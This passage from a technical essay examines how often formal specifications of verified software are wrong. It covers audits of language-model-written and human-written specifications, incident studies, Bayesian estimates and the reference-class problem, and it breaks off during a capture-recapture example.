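Jones suggests that Tokeneer may have had few reported bugs because few people used it for real work. This is a good objection, especially for requirements errors, because the card reader, fingerprint reader and door were all simulated. If the developers had misunderstood how a real door latch behaves, the simulated latch might have contained the same mistake. Barnes and colleagues cite a figure of 48 percent for the share of requirements failures that come from misunderstandings or changes in the environment. People reading an archive can compare the code with the specification, but they don't get reports from guards or visitors that the system does the wrong thing.

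A lack of error reports is stronger evidence of a correct specification when someone would be more likely to notice an error. Suppose a verified system has either one specification error or none. If users and reviewers would notice the error 90 percent of the time, a lack of reports is ten times as likely when there is no error as when there is one. If they would notice it only 10 percent of the time, a lack of reports is about 1.1 times as likely, which is almost no evidence. For CompCert's optimizations, 90 percent may be reasonable, because testers can automatically compare CompCert's output with that of other compilers. For a false assumption about Tokeneer's door, 10 percent is probably closer.

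The three systems also had advantages that many verified products will not have. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, including about nine on general tools and methods. The NSA wanted Tokeneer as a demonstration, so its developers knew their work would be on show. Developers of kernels and compilers can learn from decades of earlier designs, which makes it easier to decide what the software should do.

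The seL4, CompCert and Tokeneer teams also finished their projects. In the 1970s, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent five person-years trying to verify a secure version of Unix, and completed 90 percent of the specification but only 20 percent of the proofs. Another project from that period, the Provably Secure Operating System, never completed any substantial proofs about its code. A list of celebrated verified systems leaves out such projects, some of which may have stalled because their specifications were hard to get right. Leaving them out is legitimate when estimating P(W | V), which concerns only completed proofs, but it makes formal specification look easier than it is.

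Fame, by contrast, increases the number of errors that people find, because it attracts outside testers. Csmith's developers put "significant effort" into testing CompCert, including six CPU-years of computation, and few companies could expect strangers to do that for their product. An ordinary verified product may therefore have more specification errors than these three systems but fewer reported ones. If the maker of an infusion pump says nobody has found a mistake in its formal specification, an assessor should ask how many people outside the company have read it and whether any were nurses.

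## Specification errors found by auditing machine-checked programs, 2025–2026

Between July 2025 and November 2026, several research teams checked whole collections of formal specifications for mistakes, whether or not anyone had reported problems with them. Because the teams know how many specifications they examined, they can calculate error rates, which accident studies cannot. The collections consist mostly of programming puzzles, software libraries and exercises, with a few aerospace control components.

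### Puzzles specified by language models

In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to write Lean specifications for 3,037 puzzles from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The models used each puzzle's English description to produce a program, a precondition and two versions of the postcondition. One version defines a correct answer and may refer to more possibilities than a computer could list. The other expresses the same condition in a form that a computer can run on test cases.

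The results had to pass test cases and checks by other language models. The team then tried to prove, for every puzzle, that the two versions of the postcondition accept the same answers. In 31 puzzles, or 1 percent, these attempts exposed errors that the tests and model checks had missed.

One author also compared 300 of the puzzles with their descriptions by hand, without consulting a model. The reviewer recorded an error only after finding a test case that exposed it and writing a correction that passed the existing tests. The review found errors in 21 puzzles, and an attempt to prove one of the programs correct exposed a 22nd faulty puzzle, bringing the rate to 7 percent. The rate of specification errors was lower, because ten of the 23 faulty parts in those puzzles were programs. The rest were ten postconditions and three preconditions.

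Counting the errors that the earlier proof attempts had exposed as well, 14 of the 300 puzzles (4.7 percent) had a specification error.

| How the team found the specification error | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| Review only, after a proof that the two versions agreed | 9 |
| Both review and a proof attempt | 3 |
| Proof attempt only, because the reviewer missed it | 2 |

In the nine puzzles in the top row, the two versions of the postcondition agreed because they contained the same mistake. The pipeline derives the runnable version from the other, so both contain any misreading of the puzzle. The proofs were valid but did not help find the errors.

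Wang, Yuan and colleagues repaired the specifications before proving the 300 programs correct, so the nine errors cannot be counted directly as cases where a program was proved to have the wrong property. A correct program would have satisfied a postcondition that was too weak, but not one that rejected correct answers, and they do not report how many of the nine were of each type.

The reviewer missed one error because the formula looked right. It was supposed to mean "for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does," but Lean grouped the symbols differently. As a result, the formula also imposed a condition on values of i outside that range, and no answer could satisfy it. A proof attempt quickly exposes this kind of error, which people tend to miss because they read the formula as its author meant it.

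The team also trained two smaller models to write such specifications, and two reviewers examined 100 outputs that had passed the automatic checks. Ten had errors, all of them preconditions that allowed inputs the puzzle had ruled out. Three of these omitted the guarantee that the answer fits in a 32-bit integer. The program must then handle inputs the puzzle excludes, which can make the proof harder or impossible to finish. The 10 percent error rate is less alarming than it sounds, though, because a finished proof would still cover every input the puzzle allows.

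### Software repositories with specifications that nothing could satisfy

Ye and colleagues built their test problems from 43 software repositories, 30 in Python and 13 in languages designed for verification. Language models translated the code and translated or drafted 2,705 specifications, and people reviewed the results at every stage. Two AI agents then looked for defects by trying to prove that the reference program violated a specification, that a specification was impossible to satisfy, or that specifications conflicted with each other. The team checked each finding by hand against the original source code.

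Researchers confirmed defects in 38 specifications (1.4 percent) in nine repositories (21 percent). Both agents found 25 of the 38, and this overlap helps estimate how many defective specifications both missed.

One of the defects involved Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. It uses 64 characters to represent the data and the sign "=" to fill any space left at the end. A function in one repository takes the numerical code of a character and returns the bits that the character stands for. Two of its specifications were:

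- **Padding:** for code 61, which is "=", accept the character and return no bits.
- **Rejection:** reject any character whose code falls in certain gaps, including everything between 57 (the digit 9) and 65 (the letter A).

Since "=" has character code 61, which is between 57 and 65, the function would have to both accept and reject it. Human reviewers had missed the conflict, but one of the agents proved it in essentially one line. The team fixed the rejection rule by adding an exception for 61.

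Each rule can be satisfied on its own. Without the padding rule, an engineer could have written a function that rejects "=", proved that it obeys the rejection rule, and shipped a program that fails on any padded text. The agents could expose the mistake because someone had also written down the correct rule.

Repairs can also be wrong. Four specifications in another repository compared counts of bits and failed on inputs so long that the count did not fit in 64 bits. The first draft of the repair was also false for extremely long inputs, and the second agent rejected it.

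Sixteen of the 38 defects came from one repository, on a data-compression method called Huffman coding, so the total does not represent 38 independent mistakes. Most of the others were missing conditions, such as a requirement that two inputs have the same length. The total leaves out the repositories that Ye and colleagues audited but did not bring up to release quality, which may well have had more errors than the 43 repositories they kept.

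All 38 would have blocked a proof about the reference program. They therefore count towards P(W), the error rate before any proof, but hardly towards P(W | V), the error rate after a successful proof. The audit would not have caught specifications that were too weak.

### Harnesses that passed with the wrong check

Bounded model checking explores every execution of a program up to some limit, such as a maximum number of iterations of each loop. It is weaker than a full proof because it doesn't cover longer executions, but engineers find it easier to use. They write a short piece of code called a harness, which sets up the inputs, calls a function and asserts what should be true afterwards.

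*Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,005 harnesses from 24 open-source projects written in C or Rust, including cryptographic libraries, an operating-system kernel for embedded devices, and software for internet-connected equipment. A language model flagged statements that might not mean what their authors intended, and one of the researchers reviewed the flagged cases. The review confirmed errors in 35 harnesses (1.7 percent) across ten projects (42 percent). When the team ran the faulty harnesses, 34 passed.

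| Error | Harnesses |
|---|---|
| Comparing data with itself when checking that it has not changed | 8 |
| An assumption that excludes or mixes up the cases of interest | 8 |
| Operators applied in an unintended order | 5 |
| Assigning a value instead of comparing it | 3 |
| Comparing the wrong expressions | 3 |
| Conditions that leave the check unreachable or empty | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

One example of the unintended order comes from s2n-tls, a library for encrypted connections, where a harness was supposed to check that a function had combined a high byte and a low byte into one number. C tests for equality before it combines the bytes, so the harness compared only the low byte with the function's result, then combined the outcome of that comparison with the high byte. Any nonzero value counts as a pass, so with a high byte of 3 the check passed whatever the function had produced.

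A harness for a Rust library for x86-64 processors was meant to separate ordinary addresses from those that should make the program stop with an error. Its condition was "the address is not A, or it is not B." Every address differs from at least one of the two, so the condition was always true and left no ordinary addresses to check. The tool reported success without examining anything. Silva and colleagues would call this specification vacuous.

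The true rate of wrong properties is probably higher than 1.7 percent. The researchers did not read every harness independently of the model, so they would have missed errors that it failed to flag. Many of the harnesses also state no property of their own and rely on the tool's built-in checks for problems such as invalid memory access, and including them lowers the rate. The researchers also counted as errors only statements that departed from what their writers apparently intended, so a clearly written check for something unimportant would not count.

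### Broken programs that still verified

Amaral and colleagues looked for specifications that were too weak. Like Fonseca and colleagues, they deliberately broke verified code and ran the verifier again. Their tool made 118,458 small changes to 794 Dafny programs, including exercises and some industrial code. In the average program, the specification caught 82 percent of the changes that gave a clear result.

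One person spent eight hours examining the 284 changes that escaped detection in functions with postconditions, across 24 randomly selected files. Of these changes, 157 did not affect the program's behavior and 77 pointed to five weak specifications. The other 50 were inconclusive, so the files may contain more weaknesses.

The five specifications were in different files, so 5 of the 24 files (21 percent) contained one. With such a small sample, the 95 percent interval runs from about 9 to 40 percent. The files contained 79 functions, so the rate per function was 6 percent.

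Three of the five specifications left out part of what the program was supposed to do. One program, for example, should return every element that appears in both of two lists. Its specification required every returned element to appear in both lists, but did not require the program to return all such elements, so a program that always returned an empty list would have passed. Another specification, for adding a value to a search tree, did not require the tree to contain the value afterwards.

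Weak specifications like these easily go unnoticed in small programs because nothing else relies on them. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a linked-list library in which the specification of the function that adds an item guaranteed only that the result would be some list, not which one. The function's own proof succeeded, but a program that added items and then asked for the list's length could not be verified, because the specification did not guarantee that the list was short enough for the length function. In a large verified system, other proofs test the internal specifications in this way, but not the outermost specification, which only users rely on.

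### Aerospace requirements formalized twice

The audit closest to safety-critical software is *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (Wang, Farrell and colleagues, 2025), which used nine control components from Lockheed Martin, such as a monitor that compares three redundant signals and an airspeed warning system. A NASA team had already translated the components' 58 requirements into formal properties by hand. Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, translate the same requirements, then compared the two sets of properties.

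The model's property was logically equivalent to the hand-written one in 46 cases, or 79 percent. The earlier team could formulate only 54 of the requirements, so the model matched 85 percent of those that could be compared.

The model caused only some of the mismatches. It misinterpreted two requirements and swapped the properties for two others. In another case, the NASA team had assumed that the aircraft's weight was greater than zero, but this assumption was not in the requirements document and the model did not add it. The document was also partly wrong about the signal monitor. It described any difference between the signals as a fault, whereas the system was meant to go with the majority and treat the odd signal as faulty. Wang, Farrell and colleagues note that their method cannot recognize a mismatch of this type.

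The comparison also revealed an error by the NASA team. In the property for one of the control-loop requirements, they had connected part of the logic to the constant 0 instead of to an operation that adds 1. The verification tool would therefore have ignored cases in which an input exceeded 50, and could have missed a safety violation. Nobody had set out to audit the hand-written properties, which were the standard for judging the model. Both sets of properties may share other mistakes, which would have counted as matches.

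### People compared with language models

The larger audits differ in who wrote the specifications, but also in how hard anyone looked for errors and which kinds they could find.

| Collection | Main authors of the specifications | Specification errors | Errors that passed a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode puzzles | Language models | 14 in 300 puzzles (4.7%) | 9 passed a proof that two versions agreed |
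| Software repositories | Language models, with human review | 38 in 2,705 specifications (1.4%) | None, for the reference program |
| C and Rust harnesses | Mostly people | 35 in 2,005 harnesses (1.7%) | 34 |
| Dafny programs | People and language models | 5 in 79 functions (6%) | 5 |

The 4.7 percent for the models in the top row is not directly comparable with the 1.7 percent for the people who wrote most of the harnesses. Kolyakov and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in only 5 percent of the harnesses. A person checked every part of the 300 puzzles, while people checked mainly the harnesses that a model had flagged. A puzzle also has a complete specification of the answer, which leaves more room for error than a harness that checks one or two facts.

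The Dafny sample also does not show whether programs written by language models are more likely to have weak specifications. Models wrote four of the five programs with weak specifications, but Amaral and colleagues do not report how many of the 24 files came from models. If most did, four out of five would be unsurprising.

For a fair comparison, people and models must formalize the same requirements, and the reviewer must not assume that either version is correct. The aerospace study meets only the first condition. It found at least four mistakes by the model and one by the NASA team, but the researchers were looking for the model's mistakes and found the human one by accident. A newer model might also do better than the one from 2024.

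In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked three models for the specifications needed to verify 303 C functions. When the models started from English descriptions of the intended behaviour, 83 percent of the resulting preconditions and postconditions preserved or strengthened it, compared with 97 percent when they started from formal conditions. The English descriptions were ambiguous, and the human reviewers disagreed with one another more than 275 times about the 909 results based on them as a result. Some of the apparent errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of an unclear description.

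The kinds of mistake overlap too. A misgrouped formula appears both in the model-written puzzles and in s2n-tls, where Kolyakov and colleagues found no sign of AI assistance. On this evidence, an assessor has no good reason to assume that specifications written by people have a lower error rate than those written by models.

### Most of these programs are not safety-critical

The audited programs include LeetCode puzzles and teaching exercises, in which a mistake harms nobody. The cryptographic and embedded code among the harnesses is general-purpose software, and the aerospace components are benchmark examples of 41 to 251 lines. There are reasons to expect either higher or lower error rates in safety-critical products.

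The rates could be lower in safety-critical software because its developers usually spend more effort on each specification. The median LeetCode puzzle took the pipeline 23 minutes and cost 47 cents, and only one person reviewed the 300 that were read in full. Hazard analysis and reviews of safety-critical software should catch many of the simpler mistakes.

It is unusually easy, however, to know what the software should do in these puzzles, because each comes with a written description, worked examples and a reference solution. Like the distributed-system prototypes, the puzzles involve no machinery. The auditors treated the description as correct and counted only departures from it, so they could not have counted requirements missing from the description. Lutz found that missing requirements were the most common underlying flaw in safety-related spacecraft errors. The water-supply alarm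 would have passed such an audit if its description had asked for a warning about low pressure.

The second bias is probably larger for systems that control physical equipment. Careful review can reduce errors in translating written requirements into logic, so 1 to 6 percent per specification may overestimate the rate for a well-run safety project. But an audit that starts from the written requirement misses mistakes about what the system needs to do. The only audit here that used engineering requirements found a faulty requirements document among nine components.

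## What the studies counted and why their percentages differ

Most of the audits of formal specifications found error rates of about 1 to 6 percent, whereas HSE's *Out of control* (2003) attributed 44 percent of incidents to specification. These figures are compatible because the researchers counted different things, divided by different totals and looked at different points in a system's life.

| Study | What they counted | Out of | When people found the errors | Who classified them | Figure |
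|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lutz, Voyager and Galileo | Missing requirements | Safety-related errors in which someone had failed to recognize a requirement | System testing | Lutz | Nearly half |
| Lutz and Mikulski, Mars rovers | Missing or incomplete requirements that led to software changes | 218 software changes, or 463 reports | System testing | Two researchers | 21% or 10% |
| Lutz and Mikulski, seven spacecraft | New software requirements | 44 software changes, or 189 critical reports | In flight | Two researchers | 25% or 6% |
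| Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill | Changes to requirements documents | About 2,500 change requests | Development to orbit | Project analysts | 53% |
| HSE | Inadequate specification as the primary cause | 34 incidents | After the incident | HSE | 44% |
| Prokop | Problems that extra code could have averted | 55 incidents | After the incident | Two NASA teams | 40% |
| Fonseca and colleagues | Specification bugs | 16 bugs, or 3 systems | After the proofs | The researchers, with comments from developers | 13% or 67% |
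| Wang and colleagues, LeetCode | Puzzles with a specification error | 300 puzzles | Before the proofs of the programs | One author, plus proof attempts | 4.7% |
| Ye and colleagues | Defective specifications | 2,705 specifications, or 43 repositories | Before release | AI agents, then the researchers | 1.4% or 21% |
| Kolyakov and colleagues | Harnesses with an unintended check | 2,005 harnesses, or 24 projects | In published code | A language model, then a researcher | 1.7% or 42% |
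| Amaral and colleagues | Weak specifications | 79 functions, or 24 files | After verification | One person | 6% or 21% |
| *SWE-Proof* | Specifications that a wrong program could satisfy | 2,997 specifications | In a final audit | AI models | 0.07% |

The table leaves out seL4, CompCert and Tokeneer because nobody has published a total that would turn their error counts into a comparable rate.

### What the studies agree on

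Requirements or specification errors appeared in every setting studied, from spacecraft in flight to interview puzzles. Many were omissions. Engineers added a requirement in all 11 in-flight cases, IronFleet's specification left out exactly-once execution, and CompCert's description of the PowerPC left out a limit. Ye and colleagues attributed 17 of their 38 defects (45 percent) to a missing condition. Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, describes two causes of the inadequate specifications among HSE's 34 incidents, both omissions. In some cases nobody had analysed the equipment's hazards thoroughly enough, and in others nobody had considered what a critical failure of the control system would mean for the specification.

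Hindsight probably exaggerates the dominance of omissions. After an accident, someone can often think of a line of code that would have prevented it, which is Prokop's test for missing code. Omissions were also less dominant in the audits. Ye and colleagues attributed 18 of the defects in their study to mistranslation, and most of the faulty harnesses contained writing slips.

An omission can make a specification either too strong or too weak. Three of the specifications that Ye and colleagues repaired stated that combining two bitmasks (rows of on-off flags) gives a result as long as the first one. This is false when the second bitmask is shorter, and the specifications omitted the condition that the lengths must match. They were therefore too strong, and any valid attempt to prove them would have failed. IronFleet's specification was too weak because it omitted a requirement on the output,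 so the proof succeeded anyway. Omissions like IronFleet's are a greater risk to someone relying on a finished proof, but a count of "missing content" includes both kinds.

### Why the percentages differ

The percentages reported by Ye and colleagues and by Kolyakov and colleagues change by a factor of more than ten when the unit counted changes. Ye and colleagues found defects in 1.4 percent of specifications but 21 percent of repositories. A repository had 63 specifications on average, so if errors occurred independently, a repository of that size would have a 59 percent chance of containing at least one. The observed 21 percent is much lower, partly because repositories differ in size and partly because errors cluster (16 of the 38 errors were in the Huffman repository). It is therefore unsafe to convert a rate per specification into a rate per system by arithmetic alone.

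HSE and Prokop included only cases in which something had gone wrong or nearly had. JPL's engineers filed a report only when something surprised them. The auditors' percentages are much lower because they also examined specifications that had caused no trouble.

The error rate a study reports also depends on how its auditors searched. For *SWE-Proof*, AI models attacked specifications for software repairs in two ways. Some tried to write a wrong program that would still verify, and succeeded twice in 2,997 cases. Others looked for a scenario in which the specification and the original problem report disagreed, and found none in 3,002 cases. If the models would have noticed a disagreement, finding none in 3,002 cases would normally put the true rate below about 0.1 percent. *SWE-Proof* reports that the researchers calibrated the audit on specifications built in another way. The totals also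 pool four verification backends, so some of the specifications may describe the same repair. A person found errors in the 300 puzzles that Wang and colleagues reviewed after language-model judges had passed them, so a clean result from AI auditors deserves some caution.

The overlap between two auditors' findings gives a rough estimate of how many defects both missed. In Ye and colleagues' study, one auditing agent found 33 defects and the other found 30, with 25 in common, for a total of 38 distinct defects. If the agents had searched independently, the estimated total would be 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40, leaving two undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, since both agents are likely to miss the same difficult cases.

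HSE sorted its incidents by the stage at which the cause arose, while the JPL data record the stage at which somebody noticed the problem. The two can be years apart. In one incident that Brazendale describes, a gas valve at a chemical plant opened by itself and the gas ruptured a vent line. An electrical connection had been missing since the control system was commissioned six years earlier, but the fault appeared only under a particular combination of plant conditions. HSE's method classifies this as an installation error, whereas a log of discoveries would place it in operation.

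The rover testers found 46 missing or incomplete requirements, so Brazendale is too pessimistic in writing that no amount of testing at the end will find the problem if a specification is wrong. The claim does hold for tests whose expected results come straight from the faulty specification, and a proof against that specification has the same limitation.

People who rely on a proof need to know whether an error survives the checking. The errors in most of the faulty harnesses did, while the defects that Ye and colleagues reported would not have.

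**The definition.** Suppose the water-supply alarm from the start stayed silent because someone had closed the valve, and a building burned down.

- HSE would probably record an inadequate specification.
- Prokop might not record missing code, because the program received only the gauge reading and no extra code could have told it about the valve.
- Lutz and Mikulski would record a new procedure, not a new software requirement, if the site's response was to have staff check the valve every morning.
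- An auditor comparing the formal specification with a written request for a low-pressure alarm would record no error.

Some studies would therefore count a mistake that others leave out. HSE's category is also broad enough for readers to interpret it differently. An article in the trade publication IPESearch summarizes the 44 percent as "incorrect equipment specified for the application", which sounds more like a purchasing mistake than a missing software requirement. Brazendale, who worked at HSE, writes that "most" control-system failures may have their root cause in specification, although his own figure is 44.1 percent. He warns that the sample is too small for statistical significance.

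### A share of failures is not a base rate

Even if everyone agreed on units and definitions, the accident studies would still answer a different question from the one a proof's user asks. They estimate

P(requirements error | failure),

the probability that a requirements error was to blame, given that a system failed. The user needs P(W | V), the probability that the property was wrong, given that someone completed the proof. Most systems in accident collections had no proof, and most systems with a proof have had no accident.

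One can infer little about the base rate from the share, as two hypothetical populations show. Each has 10,000 systems, of which 100 have failed, once each.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with a requirements error | 44 | 6,600 |
| Failures caused by a requirements error | 44 | 44 |
| Failures from other causes | 56 | 56 |
| **Share** of failures caused by requirements errors | 44% | 44% |
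| **Base rate** of requirements errors | 0.44% | 66% |

In population A, requirements errors are rare, but every one has caused a failure. In population B, two-thirds of the systems have a requirements error, but only one error in 150 has caused a failure so far, because the circumstances that expose these errors are unusual. An investigator who had only the 100 accident reports could not tell the two populations apart.

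Knowing how many systems are in service would give only a lower limit on the share with requirements errors. Since 44 out of 10,000 systems failed because of a requirements error, at least 0.44 percent had one. Raising that limit would require examining systems that have not failed, as the auditors did. Even the lower limit cannot be calculated from HSE's data, because nobody counted how many control systems the 34 incidents came from.

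Shares of causes are easy to misread as base rates. The IPESearch article adds HSE's figures for specification and for design and implementation, and concludes that 59 percent of the root causes of a future dangerous fault are already designed in when a plant is first switched on. This fairly describes the causes of the 34 incidents, but a plant manager could easily take it to mean that a new plant has a 59 percent chance of containing such a fault, which the data cannot show.

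A share is useful for choosing between remedies, even without a base rate, because it gives the relative frequency of causes. Prokop combines her 40 percent with Lutz's findings to argue that developers should write a system's backup program from different requirements than the primary program. Using a different compiler or programming language would help less, since none of her 55 incidents originated in either. She also cites an experiment by Brilliant and colleagues in which programs written separately from one specification failed together more often than chance would predict.

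### What a proof does to the share

Suppose requirements errors cause a share s of all failures. Engineers then verify the software, and the proofs remove a fraction v of the failures with other causes but none of those caused by requirements errors. Out of every 100 original failures, 100s remain from requirements errors and 100(1 − s)(1 − v) remain from everything else. The new share is

s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − v)).

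If 44 of 100 failures come from requirements errors (s = 0.44), removing 95 percent of the other 56 (v = 0.95) leaves 2.8. The requirements share then rises from 44 percent to 94 percent (44 out of 46.8), even though the number of requirements failures has not changed and the total has fallen by more than half.

| Fraction of other failures removed (v) | New share if it was 10% | Failures left per 100 | New share if it was 44% | Failures left per 100 |
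|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 44% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 55 | 61% | 72 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 28 | 80% | 55 |
| 0.95 | 69% | 14.5 | 94% | 47 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 44 |

Verification multiplies the ratio of requirements failures to other failures by 1 / (1 − v), which is 20 when v is 0.95.

HSE's specification share would stay below 94 percent, because many of its other incidents came from installation, maintenance or later changes, which a proof about the original program does not prevent. If a proof had prevented 95 percent of the five incidents due to design and implementation, and no others, the specification share would have risen from 44 to 51 percent. If engineers had also repeated the proof after each modification and prevented 95 percent of the seven incidents due to changes after commissioning, the share would have reached 66 percent. These figures may overstate the effect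 of verification, since some of the 12 incidents may not have involved software.

The formula also assumes that verification removes no requirements errors, which is too harsh. The seL4 team made hundreds of corrections to its specifications while working on the proofs. Let u be the fraction of requirements failures that the work prevents. The share becomes

s(1 − u) / (s(1 − u) + (1 − s)(1 − v)).

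If u is 0.5 and the other values are unchanged, 22 requirements failures and 2.8 others remain, so requirements failures make up 89 percent of the remaining failures. That is double their original share, even though the verification work halved their number.

### Does a high share discredit proof?

People sometimes argue that proving code correct is hardly worth the effort if requirements cause most failures. The strength of this argument depends on whether the share of failures caused by requirements was measured before or after verification.

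A high share of requirements errors before verification limits what a proof of the code can achieve. If requirements errors cause 44 percent of failures and the proof exposes none of them, it can remove at most 56 percent of failures. If Leveson were right that requirements errors cause almost all software-related accidents, a proof of the code alone would prevent very few. A company deciding whether to pay for a proof or a better hazard analysis should take this limit seriously, but should also allow for the specification errors that people find while writing the proof.

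After verification, a high share of failures from requirements errors can be a sign of success. If a proof removed every other cause of failure, requirements errors would cause 100 percent of the remaining failures, even if only one failure remained in a million systems. The share would rise whether the proof helped or hurt, so a critic trying to show that it made things worse would need the failure rate, per system or per hour of operation, and a comparison with similar unverified systems. That rate could rise, for example, if engineers trusted the proof and dropped the tests that would have exposed a wrong requirement.

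The study of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar also gives figures for verified and unverified systems that can't be compared directly. Fonseca and colleagues found that 2 of the 16 bugs in the verified systems (13 percent) were in specifications, but their classification of 555 bugs in unverified systems has no category for specifications. Developers can only make a mistake in a formal specification if they write one. But a developer who never writes down that each request must run only once has left the same gap as IronFleet's specification, and an outsider has no formal statement in which to find it.

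When someone quoted the study on the system-safety email list, Faria replied that the quotation might be a bit misleading without the fact that the team had found no bugs in the verified protocols.

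## Estimating the probability that one proof covers the wrong property

The owner of a newly verified system needs an estimate for a system that none of these studies included. Suppose the site with the water-supply alarm replaces that alarm with a controller that starts a standby pump when the supply fails. An engineer has completed machine-checked proofs of all 20 properties in the controller's formal specification. The owner wants P(W | V), the probability that the specification is wrong given that someone completed the proofs. The studies can supply parts of an estimate, but the owner also has to make several choices, some of which affect the answer more than the data do.

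### What counts as wrong

The owner could mean at least three things by "wrong":

- **The specification contains an error of any kind.** For example, one property requires the controller to handle negative gauge readings, which the gauge never sends. This makes the proof harder but does no damage.
- **The specification has an error that lets bad code pass.** For example, the properties mention only pressure. A program can satisfy all 20 and still leave the pump off when someone closes a valve with the line under pressure.
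- **The error will cause harm.** The installed program really does leave the pump off in that situation, someone closes the valve, and a fire starts before anybody notices.

Each meaning is narrower than the one above it, and the probabilities can differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of such specifications contain some error and 20 percent contain one that lets bad code pass. If the installed program has the matching fault in half of that 20 percent, and the circumstances that expose the fault arise in a tenth of those cases, the chance of harm is 1 percent.

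W corresponds to the 20 percent because it concerns whether the proved properties ensure what the site needs. W also covers properties that forbid needed behaviour, since a program can be proved to satisfy such a property and still leave the pump off in a fire. The chance of harm depends on the program and the site as well as the specification, so auditing specifications is not enough to determine it.

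### Estimates from four groups of specifications

Bayes' theorem can turn a count of wrong cases into an estimate of the error rate. The calculation starts with a prior, which is how plausible each error rate seemed before anyone counted. With a uniform prior, every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible. If auditors then find k wrong cases among n, the estimate becomes (k + 1) / (n + 2).

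The last column below uses a more sceptical prior, roughly as if the owner had already examined ten cases and found one wrong.

| Group | Wrong | Estimate, uniform prior | 95% interval | Estimate, sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified distributed systems | 2 of 3 | 60% | 19–93% | 23% |
| Verified Dafny files | 5 of 24 | 23% | 9–41% | 18% |
| Software repositories | 9 of 43 | 22% | 11–35% | 19% |
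| LeetCode puzzles | 9 of 300 | 3.3% | 1.6–5.6% | 3.2% |

The prior matters a lot for three systems and hardly at all for 300 puzzles.

None of the rows measures P(W | V) for a controller. One of the two bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found was only in a test program, the repository rate from Ye and colleagues is closer to P(W), and the Dafny files include exercises. Wang and colleagues tried to prove that two versions of a puzzle's postcondition agreed, and the puzzle row counts only the nine errors that these proofs missed. Leaving out the five puzzles in which a proof attempt exposed an error gives 9 of 295, practically the same rate.

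The puzzle figure also describes one specification, but the controller has 20 properties. If each property has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong depends on how the errors cluster. It is 3 percent if all 20 properties are always right or wrong together, 46 percent if errors are independent, and 60 percent if no controller has more than one wrong property. The lowest row in the table could therefore lead to an answer as high as the one in the top row.

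### Choosing a reference class

The intervals in the table describe the uncertainty about the rate within each group, but not the uncertainty about which group the owner should use. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) explains that the probability of an event can change depending on how somebody classifies it. Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of this problem, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief, although philosophers usually treat it as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. An owner who calls 20 percent a personal opinion therefore still needs a reason for relying on one record and not another.

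*Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) repeats a puzzle that shows how different reference classes can give conflicting estimates. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only ten paid to get in, including nine of the ten Boy Scouts and two of the three Canadians. One attendee, Alfred, is both a Scout and a Canadian. The chance that he did not pay is 99 percent based on the whole crowd, 10 percent based on the Scouts and 33 percent based on the Canadians. Nobody has data on other Canadian Scouts, just as nobody has counted the specification errors in verified controllers for standby pumps.

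The advice to use the narrowest class with enough data goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. It works when the classes fit inside one another, but the classes that suit the controller only overlap, as the Scouts and the Canadians do. The nine aerospace components resemble the controller in subject, because they also control equipment, while the Dafny files resemble it in having completed proofs.

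The "enough data" condition is also hard to meet. Measuring an error rate of about 20 percent to within 10 percentage points takes a random sample of about 60 systems, and to within 5 points takes about 250. One of the nine aerospace components had a faulty requirements document, which gives an estimate of 18 percent with an interval from about 3 to 45 percent. Roth and Tolbert point out that a class containing only cases identical to the new one would be empty, so everyone has to include some dissimilar cases and can choose them in many ways.

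A hierarchical model can combine the groups by treating each group's error rate, and the controller's, as a draw from a wider population of rates. The estimates for groups with little data then rely partly on data from the others. A standard version, a random-effects model on the log-odds, gives a typical rate of 17 percent for the four groups in the table. But for a new group, such as pump controllers, the 95 percent range is 1 to 81 percent. A stricter formula, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the variation between groups from only four of them, widens the range to almost 0 to 100 percent.

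The model also requires that the owner has no reason to expect the controller's rate to be higher or lower than the others. But the controller depends on valves and gauges, which suggests a higher rate, and someone may have done a hazard analysis, which would suggest a lower one. A hierarchical model could account for such differences if it had dozens of well-matched groups, but with four it is mainly useful for showing how weak the evidence is.

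Another option is to report a range. The estimates in the table run from 3 to 60 percent, but these ends depend on which studies the owner includes and do not form a 95 percent interval. Adding *SWE-Proof*, where AI models broke 2 of 2,997 specifications, would lower the minimum from 3 percent to 0.1 percent. A range is still the most defensible of these options if the owner names the group each end comes from, because a reader who considers interview puzzles irrelevant to pump controllers can then disregard the end based on them.

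Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about people who make many predictions. If two statistical models give very different error probabilities for a large share of cases, someone can use the outcomes of those cases to show that at least one model is wrong and improve it. A regulator with several hundred verified controllers could do this if it eventually learned which specifications were wrong. Roth and Tolbert accept that no such method settles the probability for a single case, and the pump controller's owner has only one.

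### Errors that nobody found

The counts so far include only errors that somebody noticed. Biologists counting animals have a similar problem, so they catch some, mark and release them, and set the traps again. If most of the second catch already have marks, the population is probably not much larger than the number caught. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004), the method was introduced to software inspections in 1992, with faults replacing the animals and inspectors replacing the traps.

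Wang and colleagues' 300 puzzles provide two such "traps", a human review and a series of proof attempts:

| | Proof attempt exposed the error | Proof attempt did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Review found the error** | 3 | 9 |
| **Review did not** | 2 | unknown |

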